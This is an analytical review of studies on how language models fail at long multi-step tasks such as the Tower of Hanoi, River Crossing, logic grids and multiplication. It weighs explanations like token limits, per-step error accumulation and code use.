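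The opening moves are no harder with twelve disks than with ten. The two extra disks lie at the bottom of the first peg, so any opening that is legal with ten disks is also legal with twelve. The shortest twelve-disk solution even begins with all 1,023 moves of the shortest ten-disk solution. A model that carried out one procedure equally reliably at both sizes would tend to go wrong at about the same place. With so few attempts, chance may explain part of the difference, but Claude seems to have approached the two puzzles differently.

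### Room to write the answer

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Lawsen argues that the models ran out of tokens. The comment estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so the complete list of moves for n disks takes about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1). Twelve disks need about 40,950 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, but thirteen need about 81,910. The Apple team removed all puzzles with more than twelve disks from the revised paper.

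Token limits can't explain failures at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. In an earlier version of the comment, Lawsen assumed that models copied out the growing list at every step, which would use up the limit at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. Lawsen concedes in the revised comment that most models collapsed before nine disks, well within their limits.

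Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, make a similar argument, using a figure of eight tokens per move. They calculate that models run out of tokens at about thirteen disks and say this matches the failures Apple reported, but those failures began five or six disks earlier.

A replication also counts against the argument. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models on puzzles with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, but accuracy still fell to near zero. They ran each setting only once, so their results confirm the general pattern but not the exact puzzle size at which the decline begins.

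### Stopping early by choice

A model might also stop before it reaches any limit. Lawsen cites a Twitter user's replication in which a model working on the Tower of Hanoi wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Lawsen argues that such models understand the solution and choose not to write all of it, so an automatic checker wrongly counts the unfinished answer as a failure to reason.

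Some failures probably did occur because the model stopped early. But stopping early leaves a list of moves unfinished, and the Apple team's simulator detected illegal moves. With eight disks, the first illegal move came around move 40 or 50 of 255. The researchers also kept only answers in the requested format, which should have removed many abbreviated ones.

A model can make an illegal move and also stop too soon in the same answer. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B, without its thinking mode, made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk puzzle, then broke the rules by putting disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3. It continued to move 63 and announced that the puzzle was finished, although seven disks take 127 moves. Six disks would take 63, so it may have lost count of the disks.

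In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) removed most of the reason to abbreviate by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials for each setting, with three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks upward. When two copies of Gemini took turns and discussed the puzzle, they began to struggle at four disks. They made mostly legal moves but got stuck in loops.

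Su and colleagues found similar loops when they let models use a program to move one disk at a time. The program blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one, so the models didn't have to keep track of the disks. The models still did worse than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. With eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position repeated what it had done there about 40% of the time. Only the ordinary versions of the models used this program, so the result may not apply to reasoning models.

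A model that starts in the middle of a game has to work out what the next move should achieve, even if it knows exactly where the disks are. This may be why short requests didn't help here but did work in the twenty-disk run by Meyerson and colleagues, which used voting and gave the model the strategy in its prompts.

A weaker form of Lawsen's argument could still be true. A model might reason less about a puzzle that looks too long, and then make more mistakes in the moves it does write. Khan and colleagues compare this to a person who sensibly gives up planning thousands of moves in their head. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found that Gemini wrote fewer tokens per request once the puzzles were too hard for it. But neither they nor the Apple team made models reason longer about the large puzzles, so we don't know whether shorter reasoning causes the errors.

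### Crossings that have no solution

Part of the original River Crossing test was invalid because some of the puzzles had no solution. A boat with four or more seats can take any number of pairs across, but a three-seat boat can take at most five pairs and a two-seat boat at most three. Lawsen pointed out that the Apple team had used the three-seat boat for six or more pairs and counted every attempt as a failure.

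The revised paper includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It says that larger groups need a bigger boat, which changes the puzzle's structure, but doesn't explicitly state that the larger puzzles in the original version were impossible. It also says that this does not affect the main finding, because most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs in a two-seat boat, which is solvable.

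Claude had trouble even with two pairs. In a printed example of its thinking, it rejected legal moves on the mistaken grounds that an actor's agent was missing, when the agent was on the same bank. It then missed a real violation and gave an invalid answer. The prompt already contained a valid solution for two pairs, to illustrate the answer format. This puzzle takes only five crossings, so neither length nor impossibility can explain the failure.

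Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable puzzles, and it had little trouble with two-seat boats, or with four-seat boats and up to 100 pairs. Its weakest results were with four and five pairs and a three-seat boat. The early River Crossing failures therefore reflect the models the Apple team tested and don't show a limit shared by all reasoning models.

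Lawsen says that models received zero for correctly recognizing impossible puzzles, but doesn't report how often this happened. A model's statement that a puzzle is impossible is also not good evidence that it has found a proof. Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini several solvable versions without tools, including one with five pairs and a three-seat boat. It failed to solve them and in some cases wrote that they were "logically impossible."

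### Writing a program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen disks. A complete list would have 32,767 moves, but the models finished in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen reports very high accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, but acknowledges that there were too few trials for a reliable estimate.

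This suggests that the models knew how to solve the puzzle but failed in carrying out the solution. It is weaker evidence for Lawsen's claim that their reasoning was intact, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model can write the program from memory.

Shojaee and colleagues justify not allowing code partly by comparing their test to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to test the students' understanding. Excluding code is reasonable in a study of what a model can do in text alone, but such a study doesn't justify conclusions about what the same model can do with a computer.

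Khan and colleagues call the difference an "agentic gap" because, they argue, the models can plan a solution but lack the means to carry it out. They let the reasoning model o4-mini and the ordinary model GPT-4o run Python. Both solved River Crossing with five pairs in a three-seat boat, usually by using a program to search the possible crossings. With twenty pairs in a four-seat boat, GPT-4o used a faulty plan and didn't notice. The first plan o4-mini tried also failed, but the model found the error by running a simulation and switched to a correct method.

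The evidence comes from individual chat sessions, so it shows what can happen but not how often. The twenty-pair puzzle is also easier than its size suggests, because one pair can stay with the boat and take the other pairs across one at a time. This keeps every actor with their own agent, so no rule is broken.

### Supplying the algorithm

In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues added a solution procedure to the prompts for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Accuracy hardly changed and still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. The researchers found this surprising because following a procedure should take much less work than finding one. They concluded that reasoning models have a limited ability to follow logical steps.

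For Checker Jumping, the procedure the researchers supplied saves very little work. It tells the model to try sliding or jumping each checker in turn, continue from the new position, and go back whenever it gets stuck. A model could have worked out this exhaustive search from the rules. The researchers ran this test to answer critics who thought the Tower of Hanoi was too familiar, but a model following the procedure still has to find the solution.

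A better procedure exists. With two checkers on each side, the board starts as R R _ B B, where red moves only to the right and blue only to the left. Suppose a red checker slides, giving R _ R B B. If the other red checker follows, the board becomes _ R R B B and nobody can move. If a blue checker jumps instead, the board becomes R B R _ B and play continues. Pushkin and Abbé describe a few patterns that lead to dead ends like _ R R B B. Any legal move that avoids these patterns leads to a solution, so the player never has to undo a move.

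Their models had this rule and still failed on long boards. Usually, o4-mini chose the right move but then copied the board incorrectly, often leaving out one checker from a long row of the same color. GPT-5.2 sometimes added one. Transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols, and the researchers suggest numbering the checkers to make this easier. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the disks are already numbered, o4-mini's errors came mainly from choosing the wrong move.

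With a method of looking ahead and voting, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers on each side, which take 323 moves. Its solutions used about 44 million tokens on average. When the model simply made one move at a time, it used about 600,000 tokens but never solved a puzzle of that size.

The Tower of Hanoi procedure for moving n disks is to move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the n − 1 disks onto it. The same steps apply to each smaller stack. For models that could already write this as a program, including it in the prompt added no new information.

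The recipe is also awkward to follow by hand, because with eight disks the solver may have to keep track of eight unfinished stages at once. A much simpler rule produces the same moves. On every other move, starting with the first, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction, which depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. On each move in between, the player makes the only legal move of another disk. The player needs to know only the direction, the current position and the previous move. Repeating the Apple experiment with this rule would make it more informative.

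### Why the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty

Shojaee and colleagues call the number of moves "compositional depth." This differs from the depth of a computation graph, because a player may be able to find a later move without working through the earlier ones. In the shortest Tower of Hanoi solution, with disks numbered from the smallest, the number of the disk that moves at step k is one more than the number of times 2 divides k. Step 40, which is 2 × 2 × 2 × 5, moves disk 4. A similar formula gives the pegs. Someone with enough help could therefore calculate all 255 moves for eight disks at the same time instead of one after another.

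A River Crossing puzzle can take more moves than another and still be easier to solve. With 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, one pair can ferry the others in 99 trips across and 98 back, all following the same pattern. With three pairs and a two-seat boat, the solution takes only 11 crossings, but the player has to search for a sequence that keeps everyone safe.

| Puzzle | Moves | How to find the next move | Result without tools |
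|---|---|---|---|
| River Crossing, 3 pairs, two seats | 11 | Search | Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, typically around move 4 |
| Checker Jumping, 4 on each side | 24 | Avoid dead ends | The Apple team's models collapsed |
| Tower of Hanoi, 5 disks | 31 | Follow a fixed rule | Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect |
| River Crossing, 100 pairs, four seats | 197 | Repeat one round trip | Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded reliably |

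Lawsen makes the same point about Blocks World. A solution close to the shortest is easy to find, but no known fast method always finds the shortest. Lawsen quotes the prompt as asking for the "minimum sequence of moves," which would make the task much harder than the simulator required. The prompt printed in the revised Apple paper doesn't include the word "minimum."

Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that the number of moves doesn't predict which puzzle will be harder for a model. They suggest that large River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so models may have been trained on fewer examples of them. For this reason, they mainly compare different sizes of the same puzzle.

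Even that comparison can mislead, because each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and none with nine disks. A constant error rate per move could produce this apparent collapse, since it would predict a success rate of only about 3% with nine disks. A model with that success rate would fail 25 attempts in a row more than 40% of the time.

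The Apple team also tested whether random token sampling caused the collapse. When DeepSeek-R1 always used the most likely token, its accuracy collapsed at eight disks, slightly earlier than with random sampling. This rules out randomness as the main cause, but small errors may still have accumulated, because the most likely token can also be wrong.

Raju and Netrapalli kept the number of disks at ten and varied the number of moves by asking for shorter or longer opening parts of the solution. They also numbered the disks at random, so models couldn't repeat a memorized list of moves. Accuracy fell as the requested part grew longer, and their threshold formula fitted the decline. They conclude that accuracy fell because small errors built up, not because the models' reasoning failed. This is a good explanation for much of the decline, but it doesn't explain why Claude made its first mistake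 sooner with twelve disks than with ten.

### Newer models on the same puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six reasoning models, without tools, on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of its tests across all puzzles and difficulty levels, and Gemini 3 Pro passed more than 70%. Both did well on River Crossing at levels where most of the other models often failed, and GPT-5 Pro kept solving Checker Jumping at higher difficulty than any other model.

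The models ranked differently on the Tower of Hanoi. All six solved the two easiest levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro, the strongest model overall, failed at that level. So newer models can solve larger puzzles than models from early 2025 could, but a model that does well on one puzzle may do badly on another. Developers have since released stronger models than any of these.

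Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should get worse gradually, and that a sudden fall in accuracy points to pattern matching. Their own formula for the chance of success contradicts this. If every move is correct with the same probability, accuracy in the Tower of Hanoi still falls abruptly as disks are added, even for a model that follows the right procedure throughout. They also used the same token limit at every level and counted unfinished answers as collapses, so models may have failed some of the longest puzzles because they ran out of tokens.

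The Apple study's best-supported finding is that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably complete the Tower of Hanoi in text with about eight or more disks, although they had enough room to write out the solution and probably knew the method. The uneven positions of Claude's first errors are also some evidence that it did not apply the method the same way at every size. The drop in thinking tokens appeared in several models, but its cause is unknown. None of these findings establishes a fundamental limit on reasoning models.

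## How far models of 2025 and 2026 get, with and without code

Dziri and colleagues' 2023 scores are a baseline for measuring progress on their three tasks. Models of 2025 and 2026 solve larger multiplications and logic puzzles than GPT-4 could, and much of the gain comes from writing out long reasoning. They can solve even larger ones by running code, at least when there is a known procedure for solving them.

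### Multiplication without a calculator

In 2023, GPT-4 solved 56% of multiplications with two three-digit factors and 3% of those with two four-digit factors. Models that answer without writing any reasoning have since improved by only one or two digits per factor. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve more than 90% of three-digit problems this way, but five-digit problems are still too hard for frontier models.

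Models that write out their working get further. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stayed above 50% when multiplying numbers of up to eight digits, while smaller models collapsed at four and every model failed at fifteen. The frontier models almost certainly needed written steps to reach eight digits, since they do poorly at five without them. Long multiplication takes 64 one-digit products for two eight-digit numbers and 225 for two fifteen-digit numbers. The models handled large numbers much better in addition, where the work grows only in proportion to the number of digits.

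*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested the same models with a lot of reasoning and with little or none. An answer counted as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. The scores are averages over the whole test, so they don't show where each model starts to fail.

| Model | Multiplication, most reasoning | Multiplication, little or none | Addition, most reasoning | Addition, little or none |
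|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 14.2% | 98.4% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.2% | 18.2% | 92.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 63.6% | 20.2% | 92.4% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.2% | 20.6% | 91.0% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 13.6% | 84.0% | 72.2% |

GPT-5 was worse at multiplication than three of the other four models when it used little reasoning, but far better than all four when it used the most. It does not seem to compute more than the others before it starts writing, so its advantage comes from carrying out written steps more reliably.

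### Logic grids and the list problem

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) updates the logic puzzles from the 2023 paper, which Lin and Le Bras also worked on. Its program generates 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each size, using the same sizes and much the same method as before. When the program deletes redundant clues, it tends to remove simple ones, such as "The tea drinker lives in House 3", which leaves more of the clues that only rule something out.

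Lin and colleagues measure difficulty in two ways. The first is the number of possible tables, which is (N!)ᴹ for N houses and M attributes. Five houses with four attributes allow 120⁴, or about 207 million. But a puzzle with many possible tables can still be easy if the clues allow the cells to be filled in one after another. The second measure is therefore the average number of contradictions, or conflicts, that Z3 reaches over 32 runs on the puzzle. Z3 is a standard solver program that tries out values, follows their consequences and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. A puzzle with no conflicts usually needs only straightforward deduction.

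The table groups the puzzles by the number of possible tables. The last column gives the share of puzzles that GPT-4o solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Possible tables | Example (houses × attributes) | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, any of 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 3 × 3 | 97.2% | 98.4% | 80.0% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 4 × 4 | 92.1% | 95.7% | 19.6% | 92.9% |
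| 1 million to 10 billion | 5 × 4 | 78.0% | 73.5% | 2.5% | 49.0% |
| Over 10 billion | 6 × 6 | 42.5% | 28.5% | 0.5% | 7.0% |

The reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, solved most puzzles of sizes that GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, almost never solved. The comparison slightly favors o1, because the researchers ran it three times and kept the best result. In 2023, GPT-4 had solved only 10% of puzzles with four houses and four attributes. A larger network helped much less than longer reasoning did. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of its time, solved 22.5% of the second group and 1.5% of the third.

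GPT-4o often produced the right solution but could not identify it. When Lin and colleagues sampled 128 attempts per puzzle, at least one attempt was right for 92.9% of the second group, but a majority vote was right for only 32.1%. A short program could pick out the correct attempt by checking each finished table against the clues, provided the model translated the clues into code accurately.

The early reasoning models also seemed to stop reasoning for longer once puzzles became hard enough. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview wrote about 400 tokens of reasoning per conflict, but the total stopped rising at around 30 conflicts. No known fast method solves every such puzzle at unlimited size, so the reasoning a model needs may grow exponentially. Puzzles with six houses are still easy for a computer, since Lin and colleagues ran the solver 32 times on every puzzle. These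 scores date from February 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 can probably do better.

Raju and Netrapalli more recently tested Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on the list problem. Their prompts supplied the algorithm, so the results show how reliably a model carries out the dynamic program on longer lists, but not whether it would use one without being told to. Several newer tests let researchers set the number of steps directly.

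### Chains of equalities and paths through graphs

In the simplest of these tests, a model must decide whether two variables are equal. If a prompt states that a = b, b = c and c = d, concluding that a = d takes three links. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) randomly linked as many as 144 variables and asked yes-or-no questions about pairs of them. They measure a question's depth by the smallest number of links between its two variables.

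Without its thinking mode, DeepSeek-V3.2 got about 4% of questions wrong at depth 1, 58% at depth 2 and 85% at depth 3. Random answers to yes-or-no questions would be wrong only half the time, so the last figure is much worse than chance, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as nearly random. Whenever a chain links two variables, the correct answer is yes. A model that answered no unless the equality was stated directly would be right at depth 1 and wrong at every greater depth, which is close to V3.2's results. Its errors therefore did not usually come from following the chain and making a mistake partway.

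Reasoning models did far better. DeepSeek-R1 had an error rate of 0.04% at depth 3 and 0.78% at depth 7. Both rates are low, but a constant error rate per link would make the second only a little over twice the first. With 144 variables and the density of links at which each model did worst, the error rate was 3.4% for R1, about 1% for V3.2 in thinking mode and GPT-5 mini, and over 90% for V3.2 without thinking. Random links rarely produce long chains, so this test doesn't measure how the models do after dozens of steps.

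Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, went much further, with up to 800 steps. Their prompts list the arrows of a graph in shuffled order and ask for a path from one node to another. They measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of outward search needed to settle the first move. Suppose the path must go from node 5 to node 6. Node 5 has arrows to 3 and 4, node 3 has an arrow to 6, and node 4 has an arrow to 1. The first round reaches 3 and 4, and the second reaches 6 from 3, which settles the first move, so the lookahead is 2. Path length would be a poor measure of difficulty, because a model can follow a path without forks by taking the only available arrow each time.

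On the hard section of an older benchmark for this kind of problem, R1 scored 96% and o3-mini 99%, but Rameshkumar and colleagues calculate that the average lookahead there was less than 2. On their own graphs, the accuracy of reasoning models fell abruptly at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, and sooner when the starting node had more branches. They could afford to test the full o3 model only at lookaheads of 300 and 512. With ten graphs of each kind, it scored 10% (a single success) when the starting node had two branches and zero when it had four or more.

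Token limits don't explain the drop, because R1 and o3-mini rarely hit them. Both models wrote fewer tokens as lookahead increased, much as the Apple team had found with puzzles.

Accuracy also fell on graphs with no forks, which had up to 1,536 steps. But when the researchers listed the arrows of these graphs in the order of travel, every model was nearly perfect. They take this as further evidence that the models lack reasoning ability rather than tokens. Ordering the arrows doesn't change the number of steps, but the model no longer has to search a long list for each next arrow, so much of the failure on shuffled lists must come from that search. Success on the ordered lists doesn't prove that a model can carry out 1,536 dependent steps, because it could simply copy the list.

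R1's written reasoning supports this. The researchers read 20 cases in which R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15, it overlooked an arrow partway along the path, and in one of these it wrote that the arrow was "not listed". In five, it missed one of the arrows leaving the starting node. It then usually continued correctly along the wrong branch, so one missed arrow was enough to make the answer wrong.

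When Rameshkumar and colleagues turned the same graphs into sentences such as "If someone is imuack then they are detmi", accuracy fell at lookaheads between 10 and 64. Here the model had to give only the next step of a proof, so guessing between two branches would be right half the time. The accuracy of failing models levelled off near 50%.

They also compared these limits with real data. In large knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, about 99% of possible questions have a lookahead below 100. In a collection of mathematical proofs, half have more than about 16 lines and a quarter more than about 32, near the point where the models failed on the sentence version. But a line of a proof isn't equivalent to a step of lookahead, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison doesn't show that current models fail on half of ordinary proofs.

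### Updating a state up to fifty times

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests models on three kinds of task, each with 5 to 50 updates to carry out in order. In one, the model rotates and rearranges a 3 × 3 grid. In another, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. In the third, each step adds an alliance or rivalry among ten agents, and the model must work out all the further relationships this implies.

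Chapra and colleagues tested five models, none of them a specialized reasoning model, on 40 problems for each task and length. The strongest overall was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. They fit its scores by assuming that, within each task, it has the same chance of getting every step right. They estimate this chance at 92.9% for the grid, 98.7% for the variables and 86.3% for the alliances. The table compares the scores these rates predict with the actual scores.

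| Updates | Grid, actual | Grid, predicted | Variables, actual | Variables, predicted | Alliances, actual | Alliances, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 69% | 98% | 94% | 35% | 48% |
| 10 | 25% | 48% | 90% | 88% | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 8% | 23% | 68% | 77% | 0% | 5% |
| 30 | 10% | 11% | 58% | 68% | 8% | 1% |
| 50 | 10% | 3% | 55% | 52% | 5% | 0% |

The formula fits only the variables task well, although Chapra and colleagues say it fits all three tasks. On the grid task, accuracy dropped much faster than predicted over the first 20 updates and then leveled off. A mix of easier and harder problems could produce this pattern, and so could an error rate that changes during the task.

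The alliances task was hard for every model. Only 47 of 2,000 answers were right, and models other than Claude solved almost nothing beyond five updates. One wrong relationship can quickly make others wrong, because the model derives new relationships from old ones. The task is also wider than the other two, because the model has to track all 45 pairs among ten agents. Depth alone therefore doesn't explain why accuracy collapsed so early.

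The researchers also compared each written step with the correct one. In 14.5% of cases where the final answer was right (about 120 of 850, calculated from the published percentages), at least one earlier step was wrong. The share was highest for alliances, where 14 of Claude's 25 correct answers followed a mistake. That task asks about the relationship between two agents, so a model can easily guess correctly or make a mistake that doesn't affect the answer. The overall figure is far below the 82.3% that Dziri and colleagues found for GPT-3, but the tasks are too different for this to show progress, and both figures leave out wrong answers.

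Utsho and colleagues, whose nine puzzles also included Sudoku, graph coloring and Rubik's Cube, report that accuracy often dropped by more than half past a certain puzzle size. They define a puzzle's threshold as the size at which accuracy falls most steeply. Even a gradual decline is steepest somewhere, so it would have a threshold by this definition. The amount by which accuracy drops is therefore better evidence of a collapse than the existence of a threshold.

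### What running code changes

In all these tests, the model has to carry out every step itself. When it can run code, it writes the procedure once and a computer carries out the steps. A program for the list problem takes a few lines, whether the list has five numbers or five thousand, and multiplying two fifteen-digit numbers takes a single Python expression.

Running code keeps errors from building up with the number of steps. If a model writes a correct program with probability q, its chance of success is about q whether the program runs for a hundred steps or ten thousand. The model still has to choose the right procedure, copy the problem into the program and read the result correctly. Larger problems take longer to copy, so accuracy may still fall slightly with size.

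Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested this in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* on a task that models were very unlikely to have seen. Each row of data has 12 bits, a longer series of on–off switches and a label of 0 or 1. A hidden rule consists of many terms, each with one switch and three of the 12 bits. For a given row, a term equals 1 if its switch is on and its three bits are all 1. The label is 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise.

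The model receives some of the terms and 32 rows in which the next term's switch is on and all later switches are off. It has to name the next term's three bits. For each row, it counts the known terms that contribute 1 and works out what the label would be without the next term. If the actual label is different, the next term must have contributed 1, so its three bits are all 1 in that row. Comparing several such rows usually leaves only the right three bits. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right less than 0.5% of the time.

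Koplow and colleagues first tested small Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Without code, all of them were near chance by 31 known terms. With code, the larger thinking model recovered to near-perfect accuracy and the smaller one stayed highly accurate. Code also helped the versions without a thinking mode, but their accuracy still fell as terms were added.

The researchers then gave two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 255 known terms:

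| Known terms | Sol, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, no code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Sol succeeded in 88% of its 50 attempts with code at 255 terms, compared with 1% without code. The 88% counts four attempts that ended in server errors as failures.

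Koplow and colleagues call the number of known terms the problem's depth, but extra terms mainly make the computation graph wider. The model can evaluate each known term separately, and combining 255 results in pairs takes only eight rounds. With 255 terms and 32 rows, however, the model has to work out 8,160 contributions, about half of which are 0 because the switch is off. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that code helps with large amounts of exact computation, but weaker evidence about long chains in which each step depends on the last.

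To separate the effect of running code from the possible effects of seeing a program and having extra chances to revise, the researchers first let the Qwen3 thinking models solve a problem with 31 known terms by running code. They then turned code execution off and asked for the next term, leaving the successful program in view and allowing three revisions. Accuracy was at most 0.4%. The models could not carry out the working program themselves, much like the models that Shojaee and colleagues gave the Tower of Hanoi algorithm.

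Small models also benefited from seeing the results of running their programs. With 127 known terms, the larger thinking model often needed to run code only once, while the smaller one needed several rounds of running and correcting its program. With 31 known terms, using code raised the average number of tokens by at most 35%, and the larger models often used fewer tokens with code than without it.

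Opus 4.8 and Sol are the newest models in any of these depth-controlled tests, but developers had released stronger ones by late 2026. Without code, the stronger models may well solve deeper problems before failing, but how much deeper is unknown.

### The claim of an architectural ceiling

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) argues that the decline without tools comes from the design of transformers, so training can do little about it. In the paper's main task, a model must put 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbors. For example, it can turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3 by swapping the first two items and then the last two. Guo, Wu and Yiu tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on problems whose shortest solutions take from 1 to 60 swaps.

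Accuracy fell to 50% at an estimated 19 to 31 swaps, depending on the model. On problems that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% on their own and 76% to 94% when they could call a solver. Results were similar on tasks adapted from software repair, web navigation and database queries, where GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21% to 36% alone and 84% to 93% with tools.

Guo and colleagues supplied an exact solver, so the model only had to pass it the problem and report the result, whereas the models tested by Koplow and colleagues had to write their own programs. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between results with and without the solver is therefore an upper limit on what tools can add. The remaining failures were formatting and copying errors, which were most common in the smallest models.

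The number of swaps also overstates the depth of the problem. The minimum equals the number of pairs of items in the wrong order, so a model can reach the goal without search or wasted moves by repeatedly swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order. Swaps of different items can also happen at the same time, so 16 rounds are always enough for 16 items. Eight items never need more than 28 swaps, so all the longer problems have 12 or 16 items, which gave the models more to keep track of as well as more steps to take.

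Guo and colleagues suggest that the error rate rises steadily as a model works. If it starts at ε and grows by c with each step, the chance of m steps without an error is at most:

exp(−εm − cm(m + 1)/2)

For GPT-4o they estimate ε at 2% and c at 0.1%. The formula then gives about 50% at 22 steps and 35% at 30, close to what they measured. With a constant error rate of 2%, the 50% point would come at about 35 steps. The agreement is partly expected, because they estimated ε and c from the same results, but a statistical test did favor a rising error rate over a constant one. If the standard were 95% reliability instead of 50%, the formula would give GPT-4o only about two steps.

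The main evidence for a ceiling is a fine-tuning experiment. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the ideal length, and its accuracy on long problems rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Asking models to reason for longer added about one point, and telling them how many swaps to make added four to seven. The researchers say fine-tuning should have added at least five points if models merely preferred reasoning of the wrong length. But they chose this threshold themselves, and evidence against one rival theory doesn't establish a ceiling.

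Guo and colleagues also trained only one small model on 5,000 examples, which is too little to show what training can't do, and they list both limits in their study. Deng and colleagues used 808,000 examples to teach GPT-2 Small to multiply nine-digit numbers without written steps. A study by He and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on whole sequences carried over to longer ones much better than fine-tuning on worked solutions did, but Guo and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning.

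Their theory doesn't provide the missing ceiling either. They derive a limit on how many different arrangements one attention layer can tell apart, but with their estimates for GPT-4o the limit is about 2¹⁸⁴²⁵, or 18,425 bits. Recording the order of 16 items takes only about 44 bits, so the limit is hundreds of times higher than the task requires. They propose instead that attention spreads more thinly as the text grows, which makes the current order harder to read. In five open models, accuracy was lower when attention was more spread out, but both change as problems get longer, so one doesn't necessarily cause the other. By their own calculation, the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in the error rate, and they did not measure what causes the rest.

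The results for different models are also evidence against a limit fixed by architecture. Among four open models, the 50% point rose from about 20 swaps for those with 7 or 8 billion parameters to 28 for those with 70 or 72 billion. Guo and colleagues relate this to the width of the network, which is how many numbers it keeps for each token, but the number of parameters fits the four results at least as well. The model with the highest 50% point, 31 swaps, was o3-mini, which scored above the larger o3. The researchers think this probably reflects how o3-mini reasons rather than its architecture. They ran the reasoning models at medium effort, so those models might have gone further with more effort.

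About a fifth of the failed attempts the researchers analyzed stopped too early, and about a tenth went in circles. These failures had little to do with keeping track of the items, and training might well reduce both kinds. To test for a ceiling, researchers could train models of the same design on far more examples, including with reinforcement learning, and see whether the 50% point stays where it is.

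## What accuracy on familiar problem sizes shows about reasoning

When a model solves nearly every problem of one size and almost none of the next, it is tempting to conclude that it never learned the method. Dziri and colleagues drew roughly this conclusion about GPT-3. The argument has three premises:

1. The model is nearly perfect on problems within its training range.
2. It fails on problems outside that range.
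3. Anything that had learned the procedure would succeed on both.

If all three premises are true, the model has not learned the procedure. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on a known range of sizes supports the first two well, so the argument depends mainly on the third.

Even a sound argument of this kind applies to only one procedure. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. A model could reason this way in many subjects without having learned long multiplication.

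### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

The third premise is false as stated. A model that has learned a procedure and gets 99.9% of the steps right would solve about 90% of 100-step problems but fewer than 1% of 5,000-step problems. A better premise is that such a model would lose accuracy on larger problems only as fast as its error rate per step implies.

GPT-3 also failed this milder test. After fine-tuning on answers alone, its accuracy fell more steeply beyond the problem sizes it was trained on than a small, constant error rate could explain.

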